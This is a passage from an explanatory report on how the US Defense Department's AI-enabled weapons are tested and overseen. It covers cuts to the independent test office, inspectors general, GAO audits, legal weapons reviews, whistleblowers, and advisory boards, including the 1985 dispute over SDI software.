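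Even with a shorter list, the remaining staff had more to do. The office had about 3 programmes for each authorised post before the cuts, almost 6 in June 2025 and just under 4 in January 2026. These are rough averages that include administrative staff. The action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had been given more programmes, work in fields they did not know, or both. Breaking Defense mentions electronic warfare as one of the gaps in expertise. That matters for the recogniser because an enemy may jam the drone's radio link, and an officer who doesn't understand jamming may approve a test plan that leaves it out.

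Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organisation. The institute managed the central store of test data, so for about two months officers had trouble getting data, even though the office still had the right to see the department's records. Some officers also lost access to secure rooms where they could work on classified programmes.

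The reorganisation also abolished the senior civilian posts of deputy director. According to the 2026 letter, GAO found that those deputies had put the office on a more equal footing with the military leaders of weapon programmes and had provided continuity when directors and governments changed. When the 2025 annual report came out, Carroll Quade was performing the director's duties without holding the post.

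The officers warned GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. Their warning is plausible because a test officer cannot examine twice as many programmes with the same care, though they have an interest in getting colleagues back and were describing a risk rather than a particular weapon that failed. If they are right, there may be little direct evidence of the harm until troops use the weapons, because nobody will have recorded the faults.

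### Programmes the law does not cover

Most AI will probably reach the armed forces through programmes that the law does not require the office to oversee. One route is the middle tier of acquisition, which lets the services develop a prototype or field a new system quickly by skipping many of the usual steps. By February 2026 the department had about 110 such efforts, and the office oversaw 15 of them. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more.

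Action officers told GAO that the services might choose this route partly to avoid operational and live-fire testing. GAO did not report that any service had done so, but the incentive is clear. In the earlier example, honesty was the better choice only if the chance of detection exceeded 20%. An office that covers 15 of 110 programmes examines 14% of them, so if nobody else checked the rest, the chance of detection would be too low even if the office caught every false figure it saw.

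Service test agencies do check some of the rest, so coverage is better than this suggests. GAO still suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require some oversight of middle-tier and classified programmes. For AI, Congress could base the requirement on what the system does as well as what it costs. A $50 million programme for a system that recommends whom to attack may need an outside tester more than a $5 billion programme for trucks.

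### Does independent testing cause delay?

Hegseth justified the cuts by saying that the office performed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed weapons delivery. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. Some duplication is likely when a company, a programme office, a service agency and the Pentagon test office all examine the same system. The test office itself wants to reduce it by combining separate rounds of testing and using data from every stage. GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

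Warren and Norcross say the department has never shown them an analysis behind the decision or the estimated saving of $300 million a year. Civil servants' pay can explain only a small part of that sum. If the office lost 96 posts, the higher count, and each cost $250,000 a year, abolishing them would save $24 million a year. The rest would have to come from elsewhere, such as the contractors, and some of the work may simply move to the services. Six years of the full saving would equal what the government spent on the Sergeant York, without adjusting for inflation.

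Critics suspect the cuts had another motive. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites anonymous sources who said the cuts were partly a response to the office's plan to oversee tests for Golden Dome, the president's missile-defence project. An official can sincerely believe that an office is wasteful and also resent its questions. But several missile-warning programmes that could support Golden Dome later left the oversight list.

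There is little evidence on whether the office delays programmes. In 2011 a team working for the Pentagon's acquisition chief found no significant evidence that testers typically added unplanned cost or delay. The test office reviewed 67 delayed programmes that year and blamed the delays mainly on problems that the tests had exposed. Neither review was fully independent, and both predate the current generation of AI. More recently, GAO described weapons development as still slow and linear after several rounds of reform, but that does not show how much of the time testing takes.

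Deciding what should count as delay is also hard. If a test in fog takes six months and the recogniser passes, the army has lost six months. If the recogniser fails and the engineers need a year to fix it, the recorded delay will be 18 months, but the test caused only the first six. Without the test, the army would have had a faulty drone sooner. A fair estimate would compare similar programmes with and without oversight, but this is difficult because the office tends to oversee the largest and most complicated ones.

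Testing can be slower than it needs to be. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) describes another GAO review, which found that the department's policies did not fully reflect good practice, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly. A tester who sees the recogniser's first design can ask for foggy pictures while they are still easy to get, but one who first sees it just before production can only approve it or delay it. CNAS (2025) recommended adapting test safety rules to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, since a crash without a crew puts fewer lives at risk. Reforms like these would save time without leaving faults undiscovered, but they need testers who can join projects early, and the cuts left fewer testers.

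Congress has partly sided with the critics. With Republicans controlling both chambers, it passed a defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 that requires the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. In August 2026 Warren and Norcross argued that the department was not complying. GAO had reported in June, about a year after the department cut the office's staff, that the office was still analysing its workforce and workload. The department had therefore made the cuts without a full account of how many staff the office needed.

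### Removing the public reports

On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website. The department called this a "proactive measure" to strengthen operational security. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that members of Congress were demanding an explanation. According to POGO, anyone who knew the addresses could still open the files on the department's site in mid-August. The group also posted its own copies.

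Secrecy is sometimes justified because a detailed list of a weapon's faults could help an enemy, but these reports were already unclassified, and foreign governments had had years to download them. The law requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version that needs no special protection. POGO argues that removing the links also breaks a law on publishing reports to Congress.

Legislators with the right clearance can still read what the office writes. Journalists, researchers and most voters depend on the public version, and they raise many of the fire alarms that legislators rely on. If the office reported that the recogniser attacked tractors in fog, a reporter could no longer easily find the page and ask the minister about it.

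### Testing by a robotics command

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed giving much of the authority to test autonomous systems to the officer in charge of using them. The proposal is in its defence authorization bill for fiscal 2027, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). Under section 917 of the version the committee reported in June 2026, the president "may" create a United States Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, although Arms Control Today described this as a mandate.

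If the president created the command, its commander would become the "principal operational test and evaluation functional authority" for all programmes involving robotic and autonomous systems. The commander could design test plans, choose test ranges and decide whether a system was effective and suitable. The definition of these systems covers drones, robotic boats and ground vehicles, swarms, and the AI that makes them autonomous.

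The same commander would also oversee a headquarters that writes the requirements for these systems, and the command would train forces and develop tactics for using them. The secretary could let the commander buy limited quantities for experiments, tests and initial use, in contracts of up to $20 million each. At $50,000 a drone, one such contract would pay for 400. The commander could also buy other systems, without the $20 million limit, from catalogues that the services had already approved.

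One commander could therefore specify a drone, buy it, test it and declare it fit for combat. An unfavourable test report could show that the commander had asked for the wrong drone or wasted money on it, yet the bill calls these reports "independent". The officers choosing the test conditions would serve under the commander and would know this. A team that hoped for a good score could improve its chances without falsifying any results, for example by postponing tests in fog.

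DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026) reports that the committee proposed the special testing and buying powers to speed up delivery. A command whose own troops will depend on a drone also has a strong reason to find out whether it works, but less reason to look for faults that mainly harm other people, such as one that makes the drone attack tractors.

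The services already test weapons they want to buy, so the conflict of interest is not new. But a service's test agency is separate from the office that manages the purchase, and the bill does not require a similar separation inside the command. The bill does preserve the Pentagon test office's authority over any programme on its oversight list. Independent oversight of the army's drone would therefore depend on whether the office's director put it on the list and whether someone on the land warfare team had time to read the test plan.

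## What can inspectors general, auditors and military lawyers find out?

If nobody on the test office's land warfare team has time for the army's drone, other officials may still examine it. The department's inspector general can investigate the programme, GAO can audit it for Congress, and military lawyers must review the weapon before soldiers use it.

| Who checks | Whom they answer to | What they may see | When they usually act |
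|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | The secretary and Congress | Any departmental record or employee, unless the secretary stops the inquiry | After a complaint, on the office's own initiative or at Congress's request |
| GAO | Congress | Most departmental records, though the president can withhold some, such as those on intelligence | When a law or a committee asks, often long after a project began |
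| Military lawyers | Commanders and the heads of their service | What the programme or headquarters shows them | Before fielding, and while commanders plan strikes |

The inspector general and GAO can only recommend changes. A lawyer who finds the drone unlawful has more immediate influence, because Directive 3000.09 requires a completed legal review before fielding.

### The inspector general's powers

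The inspector general is a civilian whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The inspector general's office is called DoD OIG or, since the department was renamed, DoW OIG. DoW OIG's June memorandum *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) reminded officials that the law gives the office access to the people and material it judges necessary. The office can also subpoena documents from companies and testimony from people outside government, so it could ask the drone's manufacturer for test data that the army never bought.

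The secretary normally cannot stop the inspector general from starting or finishing an inquiry. But the Inspector General Act lets the secretary block an inquiry when that is necessary to protect national security and the inquiry needs information on certain subjects, including sensitive operational plans, intelligence and other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The inspector general must then tell the responsible congressional committees within 30 days, and the secretary has another 30 days to give the committees reasons.

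A study of how software chooses targets in a current war could easily fall under this exception. The notice at least tells legislators when the secretary has formally ordered an inquiry stopped, but they receive no notice if an inspector general decides not to begin an awkward one.

### What the audits of AI concluded

The DoD OIG's main public work on AI concerns management. Its *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) was meant to cover both the CDAO's policies and the AI products it bought and developed. The evaluators found the policies so far behind schedule that they dropped the products from the review and said they would consider evaluating them later. The deputy secretary had ordered a charter for the CDAO by June 2022, but it was still a draft two years later. Officials told the evaluators that the lack of policy had caused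 confusion about the CDAO's responsibilities.

GAO had been pursuing the same problem. In March 2022 it made seven recommendations on AI, and the department agreed with all of them. By August 2026 GAO had closed six. The one still open asked the department to define who does what when its organisations work together on AI. The CDAO issued its charter in November 2024, but officials now expect to finish the remaining guidance by April 2027, five years after GAO asked for it.

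Inspectors general looked more closely at Maven, the project that identifies objects in imagery. The department's inspector general and that of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs the imagery part of Maven, announced a joint evaluation in September 2024, according to DoD OIG's *Project Announcement* (2024). They finished it 17 months later, and the report is classified. A public summary in NGA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) describes "significant progress" in fielding Maven in line with the department's policies, but criticises the agency for having no formal process for deciding which Maven capabilities to develop first. The summary contains no error rates, so a legislator who relies on it would not learn how often Maven misidentifies objects.

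Another audit dealt with the data that AI depends on. The Advana platform gathers data from 437 systems, and the inspector general found that the CDAO had not put several required controls on the links between Advana and those systems, according to MeriTalk.

In June 2026 the office began checking the status of its earlier recommendations on AI. The follow-up covers five reports, but two are classified and two others are about quantum technologies.

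### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's, Robert Storch. Each received a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". Congress had tightened the law in 2022, after Trump removed two inspectors general in 2020 (The Washington Times, 2025). Since then, the president has had to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons for a dismissal.

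Storch and seven others sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that the president had almost certainly broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them. She reasoned that he could give the required notice and lawfully dismiss them again 30 days later, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. She did not decide whether they were entitled to anything else, such as back pay, and in July 2026 she told both sides to prepare for the next round of arguments. Unless a later ruling changes this, the notice rule cannot keep an inspector general in office, though it can delay a dismissal by a month and make it more embarrassing.

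The government took nearly a year to install a successor, Platte B. Moring III. Just Security reports concerns that his actions and his earlier ties to the administration may make the office less independent. Yet in May 2026 the office published a critical evaluation of the department's plan for reducing harm to civilians (DoW OIG, 2026). Stars and Stripes (2026) reported its finding that officials were in effect closing parts of a programme that Congress had required, and might be violating federal law by doing so.

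This is good evidence that the staff can still report bad news and that Moring will publish it. But the office began that evaluation in late 2024, under Storch, so later inquiries will be a better test of Moring's independence. In May 2026 the office announced an evaluation of how Southern Command, which runs operations in Latin America, chooses its targets, and in June it began leading a review of the war with Iran (Brest, 2026, *Pentagon inspector general leading oversight of Iran war*). Either inquiry could show legislators how much officers relied on software to choose targets, if the investigators ask about it.

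### GAO's survey of ten AI projects

GAO, which is outside the department, did its October 2026 audit at the request of a Senate committee. It asked ten organisations about one AI project each: the five armed services under the department, three defence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Officials answered between June and August 2025, and GAO updated its project summaries to March 2026.

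| Question | Answers from ten officials |
|---|---|
| Has your office identified risks in using the system in operations? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Do the project's requirements align with the department's Responsible AI tenets? | 4 said they did not |
| Will anyone continuously monitor the system's outputs after fielding? | 7 yes, 3 did not know |

The six officials who identified risks may be the least worrying, since looking for risks is part of their job. An official who has found none in a target-recognition project has probably not looked hard enough, unless the project has barely begun.

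News accounts differ on the second answer. Eisner reported that four officials said their requirements were not "aligned with" the tenets, which could mean that the two conflicted. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reported that no requirements in those four projects matched the tenets, which could just mean that nobody used the tenets when writing the requirements. In either case, the officials broke no binding rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told Eisner that the tenets come from a memorandum and are not a formal instruction.

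GAO also looked at the bodies that are supposed to help such projects. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled only 3 of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being reorganised. A council that coordinates Responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because its staff were busy with other work, such as guidance on generative AI. Officials in four organisations said the council could have helped with problems they had during that time. The council still has no charter that says how often it must meet.

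In Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Marine Corps said the Pentagon's Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified networks, where much military AI runs. The air force said companies' proprietary models came with too little information about their data or algorithms. Both problems affect whether officers can answer a minister's questions.

GAO's survey shows that these gaps exist but not how common they are, and GAO warned that its results do not apply to the whole department. The ten projects are under 3% of the 378 that the department had counted, and officials thought the real total was higher. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, three "don't know" answers would be compatible with a true share of between about 7% and 65% of all projects. The officials were also describing their own projects, some of which were at an early stage, when nobody may have decided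 on monitoring yet. Still, people rarely make their own project look worse than it is, so the officials' admissions are more convincing than their assurances.

The department agreed by email to write a charter for the council and to address the division's staffing. It had done neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after publication. Its record on GAO's older AI recommendations gives more reason to doubt that it will follow through. In a 2023 review of the AI workforce, GAO asked the department for a timeline for defining that workforce, and the recommendation was still open two years later.

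### Legal review of a weapon that changes

Lawyers get involved earlier than auditors. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to determine whether international law would forbid a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined that treaty, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of weapons since 1974. The reviewers ask whether any specific rule bans the weapon, whether it is designed to cause needless suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target.

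The army's drone carries an ordinary explosive, so the last question is the difficult one. To answer it, a lawyer needs to know how often the recogniser mistakes tractors for tanks, and where. No treaty sets an acceptable error rate, so the lawyer must judge whether soldiers who use the drone as the army intends can distinguish military targets from civilian objects. If the programme office supplies only the 95% figure, the lawyer has no more information than the minister does.

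Retraining makes this harder. Suppose the lawyers approve a version that labels 1 in 1,000 harmless objects as tanks. That is about 10 mistakes over the farmland in earlier examples, which has 9,900 harmless objects. The rival then covers its tanks with netting, and the army retrains the recogniser on pictures of netted tanks. The new version finds more netted tanks, but it also mislabels 1 in 100 harmless objects, or about 99 over the same farmland, because a trailer under a tarpaulin looks like a netted tank. The drone, its explosive and its instructions haven't changed, so someone who thinks of a weapon as hardware might see no reason to ask the lawyers for another review.

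Reviewing every update would protect against this, but it would overwhelm a small legal office and could delay an update that spares tractors. A better approach is to approve the drone within stated limits. The approval might lapse if the false alarm rate rises above 2 in 1,000, or if the army uses the drone in a new region. Engineers would have to repeat the same test after each update and send the lawyers the result. This doesn't work for a system that keeps learning during a mission, because the army would be using a version that nobody had tested. In that case, the lawyers could insist that the army freeze the software before each mission.

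A weapon that passes review can still be used in an unlawful attack. Before a planned strike, another military lawyer may advise the commander on whether the target is military, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and what precautions to take. This advice may be the only legal check on headquarters software that only recommends targets, since the directive's reviews cover weapons.

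The speed of AI-assisted planning can make that check superficial. Suppose a headquarters plans 1,000 attacks in a day, as American forces reportedly did at the start of the war with Iran, and has ten lawyers on duty at all times. A lawyer would have about 14 minutes to review each attack. That may be enough to read a summary, but probably not to find out that a building labelled as a military facility has become a school.

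### The removal of senior military lawyers

In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the judge advocates general of the army and the air force, the most senior lawyers in those services. He said he did not want lawyers to be "roadblocks" to the commander in chief's orders. The Intercept (2026) counts the dismissals as part of more than a year of cuts to measures that protect civilians.

A civilian secretary may choose advisers he trusts, and a lawyer who blocks a lawful policy because she dislikes it is shirking. But advising that an order is illegal is different from disagreeing with a policy. Federal law forbids anyone in the department to interfere with a judge advocate general's independent legal advice, but it gives the adviser's job much less protection. A lawyer who has watched two superiors lose their posts may still review the recogniser honestly, but has more reason to resolve doubts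 in its favour.

Lawyers continued to object. According to press accounts, the senior lawyer at Southern Command questioned the legality of strikes on suspected drug boats in 2025, and higher officials overruled the advice. The case shows how easily leaders can proceed over a lawyer's objection when the public cannot read it, though it is weak evidence about AI because the dispute was over whether the government could lawfully attack such boats at all. In September 2025 the department also authorised up to 600 military lawyers to serve temporarily as immigration judges, and those who do so are unavailable to review weapons or strikes.

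It is hard to tell whether any of this has changed a legal review of military AI, because the services seldom publish those reviews. A legislator could ask how many AI weapons the lawyers reviewed before and after February 2025, how many they rejected or restricted, and how many reviews they repeated after a software update. An enemy would learn little from those totals.

### Can auditors judge whether AI works?

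Auditors are best at checking whether officials did what they were supposed to do. NGA's inspector general made 39 new recommendations in the half-year that included the Maven evaluation. One was about Maven, and nearly all the others came from audits of the agency's accounts. The department's own inspector general also gives much of its attention to financial problems. Sampson (2026) reports in *Watchdog flags fraud, failed Pentagon audit as defense priorities* that in November 2026, days after the Pentagon failed its ninth consecutive financial audit, the office ranked fraud and achieving a clean audit among the department's most pressing challenges.

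Procedure matters because staff without a monitoring plan are unlikely to notice a project's failures, but officials can satisfy a procedural recommendation without making any system work better. In one of its seven recommendations in 2022, GAO asked the department to plan how to bring users onto a shared platform for developing AI. The department wrote a plan, later abandoned the platform and adopted alternatives, and GAO marked the recommendation as implemented. GAO had good reasons for this, but a legislator who counted closed recommendations would learn little about how well military AI performs.

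Auditors can examine performance when they have the records. GAO, for example, traced the army's claims about the Patriot back to a spreadsheet and a draft report. GAO also has access that outsiders lack. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), it chose four defence projects from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities and read their contracts. This access matters because the Defense Department, unlike most federal agencies, does not have to publish a list of its AI projects.

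An auditor with the same access to the army's drone could test the recogniser without understanding how the model works. She could pick 100 operator-approved alerts at random and have outside image analysts study the full video without seeing the machine's label. If the analysts found that 40 of the objects were not tanks, the army would have to explain why its 95% figure did not hold in service. The auditor would need the logs, the video, a few independent analysts and a mandate to examine results. Congress could supply the mandate by asking GAO how often the recogniser is wrong, instead of whether its managers follow the Responsible AI tenets.

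### Whistleblowers

Auditors also need to know where to look, and insiders may be able to tell them. An engineer may know that the company left foggy pictures out of the test, and an operator may know that nobody has time to check the alerts. Separate laws protect service members, civil servants and contractors' employees from reprisals if they report certain kinds of wrongdoing to an inspector general or to Congress. People who work with classified information must use authorised channels rather than go to the press.

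These reports also make it riskier to inflate test results. If auditors have a 15% chance of detecting a false figure, and there is an independent 10% chance that a colleague reports it and is believed by investigators, the total chance of detection is about 24%. That is above the 20% threshold in the earlier example.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's inspector general received 4,089 contacts in six months and identified 143 actionable complaints and referrals, or about 3.5%. Someone must therefore recognise the important ones, and a complaint about biased test data may look like a quarrel between engineers. The person who makes it may also lack legal protection. A contractor's employee is protected when reporting matters such as gross mismanagement of a contract or a substantial danger to public safety, but a misleading accuracy figure may not clearly be either.

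Reporting is also risky. In March 2026 the office confirmed a complaint of reprisal against a whistleblower at a contractor in Indiana, according to DoD OIG's *Press Releases*. DoW OIG (2026) found that officials had sent complaints about the leaders of a military retirement home to the home itself for review. An engineer who heard of this might reasonably worry that a report about the recogniser would be sent to the recogniser's manager.

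Hegseth has made it harder to complain to inspectors general. On 30 September 2025 he told senior officers that people had "weaponized" the inspector general process and promised "no more anonymous complaints". He has a point, because investigators cannot question an anonymous accuser, and a false accusation can hold up an officer's career for months. The Inspector General Act still forbids an inspector general to reveal an employee's identity without consent unless disclosure is unavoidable. But that protects only people willing to give their names, and on a small AI team the details of a complaint may identify its author anyway.

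The details of a technical complaint often matter more than who made it. If an anonymous complainant says that the company removed 400 foggy pictures before the test, an auditor can demand those pictures and run the recogniser on them.

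## How useful and how independent are advisory boards?

An auditor can test the recogniser on 400 foggy pictures, but she is probably not the right person to ask whether any recogniser will cope with fog in the next five years. A minister can put that kind of question to an advisory board, a panel of outside experts who meet a few times a year.

A board lets her consult people who would never take a civil-service job, such as professors and heads of technology firms. Their promotions don't depend on the army, so they can give her a second opinion on what it has told her. Their report can also protect her politically if she cancels a drone that generals and local factories want. (It protects her just as well if she made up her mind first and chose experts who would agree.)

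Boards have little power and few staff. The Science, Technology, and Innovation Board's *Charter* (2026) gives the Pentagon's main panel of technical advisers up to 40 unpaid members but only three full-time government posts. The board may spend about $7.1 million a year, 93% of it on contracts and travel. It works only on written tasks from the secretary, the deputy secretary or the under secretary for research and engineering, and it may not advise on individual purchases. The secretary could therefore ask it how an army should test target recognisers, but not whether to buy a particular one. The board cannot demand documents, and it expires after two years unless the department renews it.

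### The missile shield nobody could test

In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was meant to build a shield of sensors and weapons, many of them in orbit. Computers would have to coordinate them during an attack that might last only half an hour. In 1985 the SDI office hired a panel of computing experts, later called the Eastport Study Group, and paid each member $1,000 a day.

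According to the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), the office asked the panel to "devise an appropriate computational/communication response" and recommend research to carry it out. The request presupposed that such a response existed and did not include the question of whether anyone could ever trust the software.

One member, David Parnas, answered that question anyway. Parnas, a computer scientist who had helped write software for a navy attack aircraft, resigned on 28 June 1985, after the panel's first meeting. He sent eight short essays with his resignation letter, and they were published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

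Parnas began by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. In a well-designed mechanical system, a small change in conditions causes a small change in behaviour, so engineers can test a few cases and work out what happens between them. In software, a small change in the input can send the program down a different path, and a large program has too many paths to test them all. Programmers therefore rely on finding and correcting faults during use. Parnas recalled that the navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and that computer trucks in Vietnam had notes about faults on their walls.

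None of this would be possible with the missile shield. The enemy could change its missiles and decoys on the day of the attack, nobody could rehearse the battle realistically, and the war would be over before programmers could fix any errors. Parnas concluded that Americans would "never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". He also doubted that artificial intelligence or mathematical proofs of correctness would solve the problem. Programming tools have improved enormously since 1985, but there is still no realistic way to rehearse a nuclear war.

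Mohr (1985), in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, reported that Commander James Offutt of the SDI office conceded it was "probably true" that existing programming methods would not be reliable. Offutt said the programme existed to find better methods and that simulation would make realistic testing possible. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* quoted Charles Seitz, who stayed on the panel, as saying he was not convinced the plan was "either feasible or infeasible".

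In December the remaining members reported that engineers could develop the necessary computers and software within several years. They accepted much of what Parnas had said, including that the system could never be tested at full scale short of war. They also criticised the contractors, who had designed the sensors and weapons first and expected computing and software for managing the battle to make up less than 5% of the cost. The panel thought reliable software for such designs might be impossible to produce at any price.

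The panel proposed redesigning the shield so that groups of satellites would fight almost independently, without constant coordination to stop two weapons firing at the same missile. It estimated that tight coordination improved performance by only about 20%. Testers could then test one group and infer how the whole shield would perform, much as they infer from 16 hits in 20 test flights that about 80% of a type of missile would hit in a war.

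That inference works only if the groups fail for unrelated reasons. If each of ten groups independently has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion. But if they all run the same program and it contains a serious fault, the chance could be close to one in ten.

Parnas and the panel also judged the shield by different standards. Parnas took literally the president's goal of making nuclear weapons obsolete. The panel did not expect early versions to be "near-perfect" and thought the shield would be useful if it left Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed. Software with a one-in-ten chance of collapse might meet the panel's standard, but it could not achieve the president's goal.

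### What civilians learned from the dispute

Congress soon ordered a study of the programme from the Office of Technology Assessment, its research agency at the time. Congress specified that the study must cover whether the software requirements were achievable, a question the SDI office had left out. The agency put Parnas and Charles Seitz on its advisory panel, together with executives from weapons companies.

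The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) found a significant probability that the shield would suffer "a catastrophic failure", meaning a loss of at least 90% of its performance, the first time it was used in a real war. SDI officials answered that the software problems were manageable and that the military had fielded earlier systems, such as the Minuteman missile, without testing them completely. *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also rejected the finding. The Defense Department refused to let the agency publish three chapters on threats to the shield, although the agency insisted that an enemy would learn nothing new from them.

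The American Physical Society studied the shield's proposed lasers and particle beams, and concluded in 1987 that it would take a decade or more of research to learn whether they could work. The physicist Frederick Seitz criticised that study before members of Congress and again in his paper *The APS Report*.

The United States never built the shield as planned, so nobody found out which side was right about the software. But legislators had learned that both sides thought the contractors' first designs were poor and that nobody could test the whole system before a war. They could act on those points without understanding how programs fail.

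They learned it partly because Parnas resigned in public. If he had stayed, his objection might have become a cautious paragraph in the panel's report. Some critics thought he had quit too soon, before the panel had explored the problem. Parnas expected the office to find experts who disagreed with him, because many researchers saw the programme as a "pot of gold". In Peace Magazine's *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), he recalled scientists who did not believe in the president's shield but told him it was "good for my laboratory". This is only his account, though he gave up $1,000 a day by resigning.

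Civilians did not retain the lesson about testing. *Political Pressure, Hasty Testing Marred Star Wars Program* reports that in 1998 another independent panel found that missile-defence officials had accepted hurried timetables and very few flight tests, which raised the risk of failure.

If the minister convenes a panel on the recogniser, she should ask what evidence would justify trusting it in fog and whether the army can get that evidence before fielding it, not just how to build it. She should also tell the panel how many mistakes she would accept, and promise to publish any dissent.

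### What happened to advice on military AI

The Defense Science Board, founded in 1956, made detailed technical studies for the Pentagon. In a 2012 study of autonomy, the board advised the department to stop classifying machines by "levels of autonomy", because these focused attention on the machine instead of on how people and computers share each task. The first version of Directive 3000.09, issued that November, has no numbered levels and classifies weapons by who selects the target. That fits the board's advice, although the directive's drafters may have reached the same view independently.

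In 2016 the board urged the department to adopt autonomy faster and to develop new ways to test software that learns. The department acted more readily on the first recommendation. It began Maven the following year but did not finish its testing manual until December 2024.

The Defense Innovation Board, founded in 2016, drew more of its members from business. In October 2019, after more than a year of consultation, it proposed five principles for military AI. People should remain responsible for AI systems, avoid unintended bias, be able to trace how the systems work, test them for defined uses, and be able to shut them down. Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted the principles in February 2020 with some changes. For example, the board wanted the department to "avoid" unintended bias, but Esper's version required it only to "minimize" such bias. The board had also named unintended escalation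 as a reason to shut a system down, but the final text mentioned only "unintended behavior".

The principles gained some force in 2023, when the updated directive required AI in weapons to be consistent with them. The board's advice on putting them into practice seems to have had less effect, judging by the unfilled posts and missed council meetings that GAO reported. Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) points out that Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 does not mention the principles. When the department publishes its rewritten directive, a legislator should check whether it still requires AI in weapons to be consistent with them.

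A former senior official told Washington Technology that such policies are "window dressing" as long as testing standards remain high, because high standards keep bad software from reaching the troops. He was not worried that the Pentagon test office had shrunk, since the services do the first tests and care most about their own people's safety. His argument is less reassuring about a recogniser that attacks tractors than about one that endangers soldiers.

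Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 as a temporary body. Its final report, in March 2021, covered much more than weapons. It advised the government to spend far more on AI research, prepare the armed forces to use AI widely by 2025, improve testing, and open an academy to train technical civil servants. The commission opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons, but wanted the United States to declare publicly that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

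The government adopted the nuclear advice in substance. A 2022 policy review promised to keep a human involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control such decisions. The proposed academy never opened, however. The commission also wanted the Pentagon's AI centre to answer to the department's top leaders. Congress put the centre under the deputy secretary, but in 2025 the department moved its successor, the CDAO, back down the hierarchy. Cuts to the test office that year also went against the commission's advice on testing.

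### Who chooses the advisers

Federal law requires advisory committees to have a balanced membership and to meet in public unless an exemption applies, such as the one for classified matters. The AI commission initially held closed meetings and argued that the law did not cover it. A privacy group sued, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled that the law covered the commission.

The rules give the department much influence over its own boards. The Science, Technology, and Innovation Board's *Membership Balance Plan* (2026) has the under secretary for research and engineering draw up the list of candidates, in consultation with the secretary's liaison to the White House. The secretary or deputy secretary then appoints members for up to four years, but must renew each appointment annually. The under secretary, Emil Michael, also directs what the board studies and receives its advice. A government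 official approves each meeting's agenda, attends the meeting and can end it.

Michael could therefore ask the board how to speed up AI and never ask whether it is reliable. Members who annoyed him might not be reappointed. The under secretary also typically signs and distributes the final report, according to the Science, Technology and Innovation Board's *Meetings*, a draft guide for members. The guide's entry on how to register a dissenting opinion is still blank.

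Members' financial interests can also affect their advice. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired both the Defense Innovation Board and the AI commission while holding shares in Google's parent company. CNBC reported in 2022 that he and organisations connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he led the commission. It found no sign that he had broken ethics rules. Executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google also served on the commission. They knew a lot about AI, but their companies stood to gain if the government bought more of it.

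Conflict-of-interest law mainly bars advisers from working on matters that would directly affect their own finances, such as a contract with a company they own. The ban may not cover advice that the whole department should adopt commercial AI faster, although such advice could be worth more to an investor than any single contract. Most part-time advisers must report their investments to ethics officials, but these reports are usually confidential, so legislators often cannot check whether an adviser who recommends autonomous drones has invested in a company that makes them.

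Some people think conflicts of interest are unavoidable on such boards. During an argument over a defence review panel in 2010, John Lehman, a former navy secretary, asked whether anyone who knew about defence had no potential conflict. He noted that the Pentagon dealt with more than 33,000 companies and funded universities. Jordan Tama, who studies government commissions, told Aerospace Manufacturing and Design that anyone who wanted to could find retired officers and officials without industry ties. Such people may be harder to find in AI, where so much of the expertise is in companies. The Pentagon could still publish members' financial holdings, and have those who might profit explain the technology without voting on whether to buy it.

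### The clear-outs of 2021 and 2025

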